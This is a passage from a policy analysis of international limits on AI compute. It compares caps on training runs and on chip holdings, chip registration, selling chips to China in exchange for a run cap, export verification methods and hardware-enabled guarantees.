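| Chip importer with plans to build, such as the UAE or India | Run cap | Equal cap | Proportional cap | Both signed a US-led declaration on AI supply chains. Poland and the EU objected to American quotas |
| State with no frontier developer that mainly buys AI services | Run cap of 10^25 FLOP or more | Proportional cap | Equal cap | None on either limit |

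The leader's first choice is the least certain. A government that worried mostly about its economy would choose the run cap, which would let it keep all its chips. One that worried mostly about its rival might accept fewer chips under the proportional cap to keep its training lead.

An equal cap would give the challenger parity without making it give up any chips, but the leader would almost certainly refuse. The challenger's realistic first choice is therefore probably the run cap, which would still cut the leader's advantage from 50 times to 5. A challenger that expected to make huge numbers of chips itself would like the equal cap less. If much of its existing stock was smuggled, it would also fear the chip count that either limit requires.

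Importers would lose most from a cap based on present stocks, because they have few chips now and want many more. An equal cap of a million H100-equivalents would leave India plenty of room. The UAE would reach it quickly, since the 500,000 advanced chips a year in its preliminary deal with Washington amount to more than that.

States that buy AI services from abroad depend on chips in other countries. In the example, the equal cap would remove 9 million of the world's 11 million chips, and the proportional cap would remove 5.5 million. These states could more easily accept a run cap, as long as it was high enough to allow a national language model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives another reason for them to want a run cap, because an unsafe model trained elsewhere could harm them too.

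Accepting a limit is easier than enforcing one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 127 records of prohibitions in these jurisdictions' rules, 56% of which did not specify who would notice a breach. Only nine of the bodies responsible for AI were dedicated AI regulators. Many governments would therefore need foreign inspectors to check a limit on training runs, whichever type of limit they preferred.

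### A run cap now and chip registration alongside

A run cap combined with a register of chips fits these rankings best, since the run cap comes first or second in every one. Barnett recommends a version in which states also consolidate their larger clusters into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. The register would give states most of what they would need for a later cap on chip holdings.

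States could begin with an agreement that doesn't limit training. In Daley's reference case, each side declares any training run above a threshold in advance and lets the other monitor it, but neither gives up the right to train. This warning would be useful to two rivals that both expected to keep developing AI. The monitoring would have to happen during the run, because a state that found out only after its rival had trained and copied a model would have no time to respond.

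Several American policy groups want to use the current talks for preparation. IFP recommends that Washington and Beijing jointly develop guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) more modestly suggests exchanging threat information and methods for testing whether a model can, for example, discover new pathogens. Neither step would limit chips or training runs, though inspectors checking a later limit would need some of the same technical contacts.

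### A holdings cap later

In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, which is a reason to add a limit on chips after a cap on training runs. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last until month 10.9 instead of 18.9. A freeze on chip stocks would keep the window at 12 months for as long as both sides complied. A 30% growth limit, like the one in the two-million-chip example, would make the window shrink more slowly.

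Postponing the holdings cap will lead states that expect a cap based on their stocks to buy chips before it takes effect. The treaty could instead base each state's share on its registered stock at the date of signature, so that later purchases would not increase it, but an importer that was about to build would object to that date.

The other problem is that the leader could change its mind, since it would have no reason to give up chips once the challenger had stopped large training runs. The treaty could make the run cap expire after 18 months unless the parties had agreed on a holdings cap by then. But a state that regretted the run cap could then escape it simply by letting the talks fail.

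### Chips in return for a run cap

The United States could also offer to sell China more chips if China accepted a run cap and monitoring. Under a run cap, an extra million H100s would cut the leader's advantage in chips from 10:1 to 5:1, and its combined advantage from about 5 times to about 3 times. At $30,000 each, the chips would also bring in $30 billion in sales.

Chips may be a weak inducement for China. Bessent said on 20 November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it is allowed to buy, while it tries to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He has an interest in presenting the controls as harmless, but American records also show that many approved chips never shipped. Beijing might prefer a promise of no further restrictions. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero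 argues that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Washington instead added restrictions in November with its rule on rented chips.

Part of the case for selling chips is that the controls may achieve little. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that rival states probably already have enough hardware for current research on algorithms. If so, the United States would lose less by selling than it fears. But the extra chips would let China run about 4 million more agents, at four per chip, and the United States could not easily take the chips back if China left the agreement.

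Monitoring attached to the sale could reduce that risk. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where a chip is, who uses it and whether its owner uses it for something forbidden. These checks could be ready in about a year, and Avellar and Grunewald think they could also help monitor international agreements. A cap on individual training runs depends on the last check, which is the hardest of the three.

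A more ambitious option is for the chips themselves to enforce the deal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that could limit the FLOP used in a training run, and a system in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding an operating licence. This would give a state with few chips leverage over one with many. The state with more chips would probably refuse, because a rival could then shut down data centres that hospitals and armies use.

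Importers could get a similar bargain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Critics say the nuclear treaty divides countries into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not, and the paper concedes that a chip agreement would face the same complaint. China's foreign ministry already raised a similar objection in November, when it criticised closed and exclusive groupings after the United States and nine partners, including India, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE, signed the supply-chain declaration. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing has courted other countries with open-source AI. Importers could therefore ask both sides for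 better terms.
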